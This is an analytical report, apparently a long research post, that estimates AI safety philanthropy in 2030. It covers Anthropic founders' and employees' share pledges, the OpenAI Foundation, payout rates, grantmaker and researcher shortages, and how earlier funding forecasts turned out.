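By 2030 Anthropic's lock-ups will have been over for more than two years, so donors should be free to sell all their pledged shares. They should also find buyers. If the founders gave away 5% of their pledged shares in a year and employees gave 10% of theirs, including the match, charities would have about 147 million shares to sell, only 15% of the number sold to the public in the listing.

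OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, so the OpenAI Foundation can't be sure of finding buyers for its shares, though it needs to sell very few of them.

### How fast donors pay out

Estimates of how fast donors give range from about 1% to 25% a year.

| Type of giving | Yearly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Giving by very wealthy people | 1–1.5% | Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, in Asterisk |
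| Legal minimum for US private foundations | 5% | Fortune (2026) |
| Foundations in practice | 5–9% | Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy* |
| Donor-advised funds | 20–25% | Ransohoff |

The rates in the first row appear to measure gifts as a share of everything a rich person owns. The other three rows start from money already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund. Anthropic's founders still own their pledged shares, so the first row is a useful warning about their giving. It is less relevant to employees who have already moved shares into donor-advised funds.

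Ransohoff assumes that 10% of all the new money is paid out each year. She calls this "pretty conservative", but it is closer to the middle of the range her own evidence implies. If the OpenAI Foundation and the founders paid out at her foundation rates, and employees at her donor-advised fund rates, together they would give $28–43 billion a year, or 7–12% of the $370 billion in assets she counts.

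Critics think even the bottom of that range is too high. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice of the charity GiveDirectly, who estimates that the ultra-wealthy typically give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. It also cites Michael Kavate of Inside Philanthropy, who could think of almost no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney who had consistently given away 10% or more a year. At 1.2%, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year for all causes, less than the $5 billion yardstick for AI safety alone.

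Berger answered in the Asterisk discussion that these donors may spend faster than earlier ones, and that 10% is "not a crazy assumption". Reich partly agreed, saying that people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or two have a strong reason to give soon, so Ransohoff's estimate could also turn out far too low.

Moskovitz and Tuna's record supports both sides. Transformer's early 2026 comparison of the Anthropic founders' pledge with Moskovitz's estimated wealth implied that he had roughly $10 billion. Excluding outside donors' money, Coefficient Giving directed about $0.8 billion in 2025, or 8% of the couple's wealth, and the rate could be twice as high in 2026. The true rates may be lower if the $10 billion leaves out money already in their foundation.

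But the couple took more than a decade to reach this pace. Coefficient directed about $7 billion between 2014 and late August 2026, according to TNW and Smith. More than $3 billion of that came in 2025 and 2026, so the average for the previous eleven years was at most about $0.35 billion a year. Anthropic's founders will have been able to sell shares without restriction for only about two years when 2030 begins. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many very rich people don't give much early on because they are busy and need time to decide what to fund.

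The founders have one advantage over Moskovitz and Tuna, who had to build a grantmaking organisation first. Reich says wealthy donors in Silicon Valley typically want to be effective, spend their money during their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organisation like Coefficient would let the founders do all three.

A middle assumption is that the founders will give away 5% a year in 2030, which is several times the base rate for the very wealthy but half of what Ransohoff assumes.

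### Employees' donor-advised funds

Donor-advised funds as a group pay out quickly. Those in the United States hold over $300 billion and distribute about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). Berger put the share at around 20%.

The average may not apply to Anthropic employees, because it combines accounts that donors empty within a few years with others they leave untouched for a lifetime. Reich points out that the industry does not publish payouts for each account. The law sets no annual minimum, and the charities that hold the accounts earn fees on the assets, which gives them a reason to keep the money invested. Reich also says that many of the new donors will be young people with demanding jobs, who could easily put off their decisions.

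The payout rate makes a large difference within a few years. If investment gains are ignored, the fraction of a gift that has left the account after n years at payout rate p is

1 − (1 − p)^n

After three years, an account that pays out 20% a year has granted 49% of the original gift, while one that pays out 5% a year has granted 14%.

Berger was less worried than Reich about donor-advised funds and did not consider them a particularly neglected policy problem. Reich advised donors who must use one to commit to paying out perhaps 10% or 20% a year. For employees, 10% a year is a reasonable middle assumption, which allows for some accounts that pay out quickly and others that pay out nothing for years.

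### The OpenAI Foundation's payout

None of the usual payout rates fits the OpenAI Foundation well, because it currently has no legal minimum payout. In the middle case, its $25 billion commitment works out to $2.5 billion a year, or about 0.8% of its stake.

Berger suspects, however, that the foundation will eventually become a private foundation, subject to the 5% minimum. On a $300 billion stake, that would be $15 billion a year. Reich suggested in the same discussion that the foundation could legally meet its near-term spending promise by putting money into a donor-advised fund, but Berger doubted that the foundation would see this as permitted.

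### What the new donors are likely to support

The largest existing donors give very different fractions of their money to AI safety.

| Funder | AI safety share of grants |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, first grants from its $25 billion commitment | 14–42% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about 35% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 plans | just under half |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | 86%, counting all AI grants |

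Coefficient is probably the closest comparison for Anthropic's donors, many of whom share its roots in effective altruism. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Amodei and his sister Daniela, also a co-founder, have since distanced themselves from the movement.

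Donors interested in effective altruism may fund causes other than AI safety. The Information reports that philanthropies are already approaching AI employees who may favour causes that mainstream donors overlook, such as animal welfare. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending $50 billion a year, including one for developing and distributing vaccines for the world's poorest people.

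Some AI safety organisations also won't accept this money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Critics expect founders to avoid funding groups that want to slow AI development. Transformer considers PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares. Groups that evaluate models or research how to align them seem more likely to receive money, provided they can manage the conflict of interest.

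More money could also go to politics. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic had given $40 million that year to Public First Action, double its February gift. The count of AI safety funding excludes political giving, so a donor who cares a great deal about AI safety may add only a modest amount to that total.

Berger expects well under half of the new AI money to follow the lead of organisations like Coefficient. If 40% of the Anthropic donors' money followed Coefficient's 2026 split, and none of the rest went to AI safety, about 19% of their total would go to AI safety. The share could be higher, because some of the rest probably would go to AI safety, or lower, because donors could change their minds or find that their preferred recipients can't take their money. A middle assumption of 20% seems reasonable for both founders and employees.

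### Published projections for all causes

The best-known projections estimate giving to all causes. They leave out the last factor, the share that goes to AI safety, so none of them is a projection of AI safety funding.

| Projection | Assets | Yearly rate | Grants to all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff, main case | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Ransohoff, high case | roughly double | 15% | about $100 billion |
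| The Economist | about $430 billion | 4.8% | $20.5 billion |
| Berger | about $400 billion | 10% | about $40 billion |

Ransohoff counts three pools of assets. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $220 billion, which is 26% of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation at the time. She assumes that Anthropic's founders own 13% of a company worth $900 billion and give away 80% of their holdings, which comes to about $90 billion. She estimates the employees' pool at $60 billion.

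Those estimates can be checked against the listing. The employee pledges and the match are worth $66 billion at $83 a share, close to her figure. The founders' pledge is worth more than she thought because Anthropic's valuation rose, even though the founders own only about 9.4% of the fully diluted shares, not 13%. Updating all three pools to current values brings her total to about $480 billion, and 10% of that would be $48 billion a year.

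Her $100 billion figure requires both companies to double in value and donors to raise their payout rate to 15%. She calls all these amounts "target annual spend", meaning the money donors would want to give if they found enough good things to fund. She says actual giving could be meaningfully lower.

The Economist starts with a larger sum than Ransohoff but projects little more than half her yearly total. Its two figures imply a payout rate close to the legal minimum for a private foundation. The gap between the two estimates therefore comes entirely from the assumed pace of giving.

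Berger's $40 billion figure follows Ransohoff's model. In the Asterisk discussion, he added that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single number suggests, especially in the early years.

Manifold's prediction market *How much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* (2026) gives a more cautious forecast of the total donated from Anthropic shares by the end of 2030, again for all causes. A copy of the market shows a 48% chance that the total will be below $3 billion. The most likely single range is $3–10 billion, at 23%.

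There are good reasons not to rely on those odds. Only about a dozen people had traded, and the market's creator counts only donations they can verify, excluding money that has reached a donor-advised fund but not yet a charity. One commenter guessed that the true total would be $5 billion but the creator would find only $500 million of it. The discussion also dates from around the time when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, about a quarter of its listing valuation.

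### PierreChuzeville's projection for AI safety

PierreChuzeville's July 2026 model is the only one of these projections that includes all four factors. It separates the money donors would make available from the amount the field could spend responsibly.

| Year | Available for AI safety | What the field could spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 billion | |
| 2027 | $0.41 billion | |
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
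| 2033 | about $6.84 billion | all of it |
| 2035 | about $6.84 billion | up to $14.86 billion |

The available money rises almost 17-fold in 2028 and then hardly changes. The field takes another five years to grow enough to spend that much each year, so about $20 billion accumulates unspent from 2028 through 2032. Donors could hold that money, release it in stages or use it to help organisations grow.

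The published results include no spending figure for 2030, but we can estimate one. Donors make about $34 billion available over the five years, so a $20 billion backlog leaves about $14 billion for the field to spend. If spending starts at $0.92 billion and grows at a steady rate, it must grow by about 59% a year to use that amount. In 2030 it would reach about $2.3 billion, a third of what donors had made available.

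The model's $6.84 billion comes from two sources. The founders have a pool of $78.3 billion and provide $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of it. The OpenAI Foundation has a pool of $221.5 billion and provides $3.17 billion, or 1.4%. Each percentage combines liquidity, the payout rate, the safety share and any other deductions in the model.

The founders' rate looks high. If they could sell their entire holding and paid out 10% a year, 47% of their grants would have to go to AI safety to reach it, or 94% with a 5% payout. The middle assumptions above, a 5% payout and a 20% safety share, give a combined rate of 1%.

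The OpenAI Foundation's 1.4%, or $3.17 billion a year for AI safety, is hard to reconcile with its $25 billion commitment. If a quarter of its grants went to AI safety, the foundation would need to give away $12.7 billion a year in total, which would exhaust the commitment in about two years. Even if the whole commitment went to AI safety, it would last about eight years.

The main result of $6.84 billion excludes Anthropic's employees. The model conservatively estimates their pool at $10.9 billion, but their pledges are worth almost twice that at the listing price, even without the company match.

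Updating the model's assets to $83 a share and a $300 billion stake for the OpenAI Foundation, while keeping the same two percentages, raises its result to $9.6 billion a year. PierreChuzeville presents the model as a set of scenarios, not a forecast, and invites readers to challenge its assumptions. The two combined rates are the assumptions that most need changing.

The main source of the money is also uncertain. In the model's pessimistic scenario, the founders supply about 61% of the funding, while in its optimistic scenario the OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57%. The largest donor's priorities could therefore depend on how the two companies perform.

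### Whether funding could jump in 2028

The model's projection jumps because it assumes both pools become much easier to sell in 2028. For Anthropic's founders, that date fits the lock-up schedule in Financial Express well, since 2028 is their first full year of unrestricted selling.

Some Anthropic money could arrive earlier. Employees can sell or transfer shares in 2027, and the founders' first release in May 2027 covers about $41 billion of stock at the listing price. If the founders gave AI safety groups 4.7% of that amount a year, the rate the model implies, their gifts alone would total about $1.2 billion by December, three times the model's total for 2027.

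The OpenAI Foundation's money will probably arrive later than modelled. A one-year lock-up after OpenAI's planned listing would last until the first half of 2028. If the foundation could sell shares from the middle of that year, it might provide half of its modelled $3.17 billion in 2028. Total funding from all sources would then be about $5.3 billion in 2028 and would reach the full $6.84 billion in 2029.

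The model's low starting point also exaggerates the increase. The model has $0.41 billion available in 2027, but Coefficient alone planned to commit over $1 billion to AI work in 2026. The model's strict definition explains part of this difference. $6.84 billion would be about 17 times the model's 2027 figure, but only four to six times Manifund's total for 2026, depending on whether the total includes the four softest rows.

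Even that would require donors to start giving at their full rate as soon as they could sell. The selling rules allow a large increase in 2028, but Moskovitz and Tuna gave slowly at first, which makes a rise over several years more likely.

### A middle case for 2030

The table applies the middle assumptions to each pool, with Anthropic at $83 a share and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

| Source | Assets | Can be sold | Payout rate | Safety share | AI safety funding in 2030 |
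|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders | $112 billion | 100% | 5% | 20% | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic employees and match | $66 billion | 100% | 10% | 20% | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $300 billion | 100% | 0.8% | 25% | $0.6 billion |
| Established funders | | | | | $0.9 billion |
| Governments | | | | | $0.2 billion |
| Total | | | | | about $4.2 billion |

Some of these inputs have better support than others:

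- The share counts come from Anthropic's filing and press reports. The two prices are recent, but keeping them unchanged until 2030 is an assumption.
- The 100% for Anthropic follows from the lock-up schedule. For the OpenAI Foundation it assumes a listing or private sales by 2029.
- The payout rates for founders and employees are judgements, as is their 20% safety share.
- The OpenAI Foundation's figures assume that it spends its $25 billion evenly over ten years and gives a quarter to AI safety.
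- The founders and employees keep their pledges in full, and new pledges or rising share prices replace the money they give away before 2030. Without that replacement, the total would be about $0.5 billion lower.
- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gives nothing to AI safety.

The rows for established funders and governments use the middle and flat estimates from earlier. The established funders' estimate excludes money from AI-company shares, so a grant that an Anthropic employee makes through Coefficient belongs in the employees' row.

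The middle case is below the $5 billion yardstick, but it would still require Anthropic's founders and employees to give about $12 billion to all causes in 2030 alone. That is around six times what Coefficient expected to direct in 2026, and far above what the Manifold traders considered likely for the whole period to 2030.

At Ransohoff's 10% payout rate, the founders would give AI safety $2.2 billion instead of $1.1 billion. The total would rise to $5.3 billion, slightly above the yardstick.

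### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case as it is.

| Assumption changed | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout rates of Anthropic donors | Founders 1.5%, employees 5% | $2.7 billion | Founders 20%, employees 25% | $9.5 billion |
| Safety share of Anthropic donors | 5% | $2.3 billion | 50% | $7.8 billion |
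| Anthropic share price | $41.50 | $2.9 billion | $166 | $6.6 billion |
| Share of Anthropic pledges that can be sold | 50% | $2.9 billion | 100% | $4.2 billion |

The founders' low rate of 1.5% comes from applying Allardice's 1.2% to all their Anthropic shares and expressing the result as a percentage of the shares they pledged. The high rates assume that both founders and employees use donor-advised funds. The limits for the safety share and the share price are judgements.

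Payout rates affect the total most, changing it by almost $7 billion between the lowest and highest rates. The share that goes to safety has the second-largest effect. Halving or doubling Anthropic's share price changes the total less, although the price gets much more news coverage.

If the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation and paid out 5% of its stake each year, with 25% of that going to safety, the field would receive $3.75 billion a year from it instead of $0.6 billion. This would bring the total for 2030 to $7.3 billion, even if Anthropic's donors gave no more than in the middle case.

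## How fast the field can spend more

At its recent growth rates, the field could employ enough people to spend about $1.5–2.7 billion in 2030. That is well short of the $4.2 billion that donors and governments would provide in the middle case. Spending the rest would take higher pay, far more computing power or projects that need few AI safety specialists. For comparison, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

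### From a grant to finished work

Several things have to happen before a donor's money produces any research or policy work:

- A grantmaker finds a project worth funding, or thinks of one and looks for a founder.
- The grantmaker assesses the plan and the people, and persuades a senior colleague or the donor to approve it.
- The new or growing organisation hires staff.
- Experienced people train and supervise the new staff.
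- Technical projects buy computing power for their experiments.

The table estimates what three levels of spending would require in 2030. It assumes that each person costs $500,000 a year, that a grantmaker can give out $30 million a year, and that the field had 1,400 full-time workers in 2026.

| Yearly spending | People employed | Growth in staff needed each year | Grantmakers needed | Tightest limit |
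|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2,000 | 9% | 33 | Grantmakers' time and a lack of founders |
| $3 billion | 6,000 | 44% | 100 | Senior researchers and managers |
| $10 billion | 20,000 | 94% | 333 | Institutions able to employ thousands |

The last column is a judgement. Coefficient Giving is already committing more than $1 billion a year to AI work and still describes staff time as its main constraint. At $3 billion, funders could probably hire enough grantmakers by 2030, but their grantees would need thousands of new staff and experienced people to manage them. At $10 billion, the field would have to nearly double its workforce every year. Computing power is easier to buy than expertise, so it is unlikely to be the main limit at any of these levels if enough researchers know how to use it.

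### The shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He made the estimate quickly and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the total to perhaps 70 to 90.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At $30 million each, 30 to 60 grantmakers could handle $0.9–1.8 billion a year. Manifund's total for 2026 is at the top of that range, which suggests the current workforce is close to its limit. But grantmakers at smaller funders usually have much less money to give, so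 this comparison is rough.

The best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants comes from Coefficient's technical AI safety team. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, reported in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and would make over $140 million in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the team tripled its staff to three grant investigators. It judged that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same.

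If that judgement is right, the team had not been running out of good projects at $40 million. But Mendel was advertising jobs on the team, and he gave no data or outside assessment of the grants. Many of the grants were also less than a year old, too recent to know what they had achieved. The team's growth doesn't show what would happen at $1 billion either, since a funder can triple a small programme without using up the best opportunities. The extra staff may not have caused the whole increase, because the number of researchers seeking money was growing too.

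Coefficient Giving has since found ways to move more money per grantmaker. It says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. It is also making larger grants. Its $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, is more than its technical team gave in total in 2025.

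Large grants save the funder time, but the recipient has to do more of the hiring and project selection. They also suit only a few organisations, and Coefficient's staff spend much of their time creating new ones.

### Projects that nobody has proposed

Funders don't receive promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, according to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. The gaps include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications for how AI models should behave, and software to protect the development of advanced models from theft or attack. Muehlhauser says dozens of new projects are needed, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised auditors.

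Coefficient's AI teams have therefore shifted from waiting for applications to looking for founders. This takes far more staff time for each dollar granted, and one team closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it. Coefficient has also launched Project Tailwind to find founders, especially among staff at AI companies.

One of Mendel's grants shows how a grantmaker can increase the amount a project can use. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked him for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. After several conversations about a more ambitious plan, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, and later raised money from investors. Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Mendel chose to report this success, so it can't show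 how often the approach works.

### Doubts about the shortage

Most of the evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from people trying to hire them. 80,000 Hours recommends grantmaking as a career and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. The comments on Muehlhauser's post include some good objections.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, among them the evaluation groups METR and Apollo. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people temporarily to assess applications and distributes millions of dollars after a month or two of work. If that method works, he couldn't see why Coefficient would leave money unspent.

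Muehlhauser replied that good groups can have funding gaps for several reasons. Some want money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient. Others could do useful work with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may also have funded a group too recently to review it again, or the group may still be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Only the last two reasons clearly point to a shortage of grantmakers. The quality standard is Coefficient's choice, and it could spend more right away by lowering it.

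Another commenter divided an estimated 1,400 AI safety workers by 50 grantmakers and got 28 for each. If organisations have about ten staff, that is fewer than three organisations per grantmaker, which seems a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the job is bringing new people into the field, so the current number of workers is a poor measure of the workload. The commenter was not persuaded, and suggested that some grantmakers might do more good by taking research or policy jobs.

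A shortage of grantmakers probably slows the creation of new organisations, but it explains funding gaps at well-known groups less well. Temporary and part-time grantmakers could close many of those gaps. A commenter on Mendel's post had approached about ten strong candidates, many of whom did not want to leave their current work but would be interested in recommending grants alongside it.

Hiring full-time grantmakers also takes people from other parts of the field. Mendel says his team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of these people prefer to stay in research. When Coefficient offered him the job, it had no other candidate left.

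### Researchers, managers and their organisations

The field had about 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The figure of 1,400 in the discussion under Muehlhauser's post was extrapolated from that count to May 2026. A Coefficient grantmaker thought 1,400 was too low because the original count missed company staff and academics. The newsletter The Counterfactual refers to a few thousand people working on AI risk.

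These counts include people whom philanthropists don't pay. At least a fifth of the 1,100 worked for AI companies or government bodies.

The number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year since 2010. The whole field appears to have grown faster recently, from around 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, although part of that increase probably comes from a more complete count. Starting from 1,400 people in 2026, the workforce would reach about 3,000 in 2030 if it grew by 21% a year, or about 5,400 if it grew by 40%. At $500,000 per person, those workforces would cost the $1.5 billion and $2.7 billion given at the start of this section.

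The supply of junior researchers does not seem to be a serious limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence on hiring, expects 2,000–2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. That is more than the whole estimated workforce, though people who take several fellowships would be counted more than once. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, has grown from a first group of five fellows to several groups a year of around 100 each. It reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work on AI safety, but the review cautions that other programmes may do worse.

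Organisations have more trouble finding people to supervise these graduates. According to the review, they choose new staff very selectively because they have too few experienced researchers to train them. Research managers are particularly scarce. Senior operations staff are also hard to find, and an organisation without a capable head of operations may be unable to add researchers. Openings for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's requirements.

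The field may be causing some of this scarcity itself. Employers often want senior staff who also know AI safety well, and few people outside the field do. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals who called entering the field their most complicated career change. They had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, technology and operations. The group is small and possibly unusual, but its members have the kind of experience that employers say is in short supply.

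The largest nonprofits are planning to grow quickly. Epoch AI expects to roughly triple its capacity. Its new grant from Coefficient averages about $23 million a year, compared with less than $8.5 million a year over the previous four years. Redwood Research had only about ten technical staff in the 2025 count. Its new grant provides about $35 million a year, enough to pay 70 people at $500,000 each, although Redwood may spend much of it on computing power. Both organisations' hiring over the next two years will be a useful test of whether they can grow this fast without lowering their standards.

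### How many people $3 billion would employ

The calculation is simple:

people employed = yearly spending / yearly cost per person

The cost per person includes pay, support staff, offices and computing power. Philanthropists gave $0.57 billion in 2025, or about $520,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field. This is a rough guide, because some grants cover several years or fund fellowships, and companies or governments pay some of the people. A round figure of $500,000 seems reasonable for a mix of junior and senior staff.

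At that cost, $3 billion a year would employ 6,000 people, more than four times the estimated workforce of 2026.

| Yearly cost per person | People employed with $3 billion | Compared with 1,400 today |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 12,000 | 8.6 times |
| $500,000 | 6,000 | 4.3 times |
| $1 million | 3,000 | 2.1 times |
| $1.5 million | 2,000 | 1.4 times |

Growing from 1,400 to 6,000 people means adding 4,600. If one experienced person can supervise six new ones, the field would need almost 770 supervisors, more than half of its current staff. Within a few years, some new staff will be experienced enough to supervise others, so a gradual increase is much easier to manage than a jump in 2028.

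The last two rows look easier because they require fewer new people, but they also buy less labour for the money. A field that spends $3 billion by doubling everyone's pay does not do twice the work unless the higher pay attracts much better people.

### The case that the field can't use billions well soon

Experienced managers and trusted organisations take years to develop, and donors can't speed that up with money. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money could take years to reach projects. Coefficient is expanding rapidly but still expects to turn down many good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. If the field's most experienced funder sees a large gap between its best and its marginal projects, less experienced donors will probably do worse.

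Poor grants can also do harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted paying for advocacy that provoked a political backlash, or for weak research that discredited a promising approach. Rapid hiring is also painful to reverse, as people discovered after changing careers on the promise of money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Supporters of faster spending can point to Coefficient's yearly commitments to technical work, security and fieldbuilding, which are on track to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024. Someone forecasting from the number of grantmakers and researchers in 2024 would probably have thought that impossible. Coefficient also reaches people outside the existing field, for example through Tsimerman's institute, which aims to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

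The reply is more convincing for $3 billion than for $10 billion. Most of Coefficient's increase consists of recent commitments, and Resolution has not yet shown what it can do with $160 million. The sixfold rise shows that a funder can approve grants much faster, but it will take several more years to learn whether the recipients can spend the money well.

### The case that new kinds of spending can absorb billions

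The Counterfactual published one of the most specific spending plans in May 2026, originally in response to an essay contest about the OpenAI Foundation's money. It agrees that existing research groups can't absorb billions of dollars, but argues that media and politics can, because people in those industries already know how to spend large sums.

| Proposal | Sums given in the plan | Main limit |
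|---|---|---|
| Films and advertising | $200–300 million for a blockbuster; $10 million for a Super Bowl advert | Whether people watch and change their minds |
| Lobbying and elections | AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025 | Charity law and a small market |
| Hiring senior researchers from AI companies | $500,000 to $1 million a year in pay for each | How many would leave |
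| Computing clusters for safety research | No figure | Researchers to design the experiments |
| Prizes for major technical problems | Billion-dollar prizes | Problems that judges can define and verify |
| Endowment | Whatever remains | Saves the money for later |

The plan's best argument for media is that AI safety already has passive public support, but few people vote on it. Voters in a spring 2026 Yale poll ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. A film or an advertising campaign needs few AI safety researchers, and a grantmaker can approve one $200 million project about as quickly as several small ones.

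But spending on media doesn't guarantee an audience. The plan itself describes *The AI Doc*, a well-reviewed documentary with an Oscar-winning director, which took only about $713,000 at American cinemas, or roughly 64,000 tickets. The newsletter that published the plan attributes this to poor distribution and recommends making films for streaming services, citing *The Social Dilemma*, which reached 100 million households on Netflix. One success among many documentaries is weak evidence that the next one would do as well.

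Political spending would use up less money than the plan suggests. Besides the $105 million in lobbying, the plan cites Leading the Future's $125 million and Meta's $65 million for state elections. Matching all three in a single year would cost $295 million, less than a tenth of $3 billion. The count of AI safety funding also excludes political giving.

Hiring from AI companies would directly increase the number of AI safety researchers. A thousand senior researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, not including computing power and support staff. They could also supervise some of the field's many junior researchers. But they would be hard to find, since a thousand is more than the 600 or so technical staff in the 2025 count. High pay might help, though many people at these companies also hold valuable shares.

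Prizes need less of a grantmaker's time because donors don't have to choose a team in advance. But a billion-dollar prize pays nothing until somebody solves the problem, so teams need other funding while they work on it. An endowment gives the field more security without raising its spending in the year the donor sets it up. From prizes and endowments, a projection for 2030 should therefore count only the prize money and grants paid out that year.

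Computing power could absorb far more money, especially if AI systems can carry out much of the research. If each researcher directed AI systems that run many experiments at once, and used $1 million of computing power a year on top of the usual $500,000, the field could spend $3 billion a year with 2,000 people, or $10 billion with fewer than 7,000. This is the strongest argument that the amount the field can spend could grow faster than its workforce.

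Critics can answer that people would still have to choose the questions and check the results. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that progress in AI is already shifting demand from junior researchers to senior ones, who are the hardest to hire. AI-run research could therefore worsen the shortage of senior researchers at first, while giving them more to spend.

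## How earlier funding forecasts turned out

Past forecasts of charitable funding were often off by a third or more, in both directions. Those made near the 2021 market peak were mostly too high, and those made just before the surge of 2026 were too low. Funders' plans for their total grants proved more reliable than estimates of donors' wealth or plans for a single cause.

Most of the forecasts in the table cover effective altruism as a whole, because its donors have long supplied much of AI safety's money. Benjamin Todd estimated the movement's wealth in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded. GiveWell (2023) published a revised forecast alongside its earlier one. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

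| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened | Outcome against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Over $200 million in grants in 2021 | Over $400 million | About double |
| July 2021 | Todd | $46 billion committed to effective altruism | About $18 billion left at the end of 2022 | 60% lower |
| July 2021 | Metaculus, cited by Todd | Over $1 billion a year from Moskovitz and Tuna by 2030 | Probably reached in 2026 | About four years early |
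| November 2021 | GiveWell | $1 billion raised in 2025 | $616 million | 38% lower |
| Late 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $500 million for GiveWell's charities in 2022 | $350 million | 30% lower |
| Late 2021 | Open Philanthropy | The same again in 2023 | $100 million | 80% lower |
| Early 2022 | FTX Future Fund | At least $100 million in 2022, at most $1 billion | $100–132 million granted, not all of it paid | Minimum met on paper |
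| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | About $800 million in grants in 2022 | Over $650 million | About 19% lower |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | About $1.2 billion in 2025 | Just over $1 billion | About 17% lower |
| July 2022 | GiveWell | $500–600 million raised in 2022 | About $600 million | Top of the range |
| April 2023 | GiveWell | 50% chance of $400–800 million in 2025 | $616 million | Inside the range |
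| December 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $175 million for GiveWell's charities in 2026 | $1 billion committed | 5.7 times as much |
| Early 2026 | Transformer | Anthropic founders' pledge worth $37.8 billion at an unchanged valuation | $112 billion at listing | 3 times as much |
| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026 | On track to nearly triple | Far higher |
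| May 2026 | Ransohoff | Founders' pledge worth about $90 billion | $112 billion at listing | 24% higher |

### Todd's estimate of $46 billion

Todd's total consisted of $22.5 billion from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, $16.5 billion from the team behind FTX and about $7 billion from everyone else. The FTX money vanished when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value that year. Halving the Moskovitz figure, removing FTX and leaving the rest unchanged gives about $18 billion. The true figure may have been lower, because some of the other donors also held cryptocurrency.

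Todd had warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value and that his total could be off by $10 billion. The total fell by about $28 billion. In a talk that year, 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, he gave a much wider margin of a factor of five either way, which would have covered the loss.

He applied the largest discounts for broken promises to the smallest sums. He assumed that 80% of the money promised by members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income, would never arrive. But he took only 10% off Moskovitz's fortune, and his figure for the FTX team was slightly higher than Forbes's estimate of founder Sam Bankman-Fried's entire wealth.

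Todd's expectations for yearly grants held up much better. He put them at $420 million, about 1% of the assets, and his comments on future growth imply roughly $1.3 billion a year at some point between 2026 and 2031. Coefficient alone directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and more than twice that in 2026. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) reported that the philosopher William MacAskill pictured donors eventually giving $2 billion a year to effective altruism causes, a level Coefficient has now passed on its own. Grants could grow while assets shrank because donors had been giving away so little of what they had.

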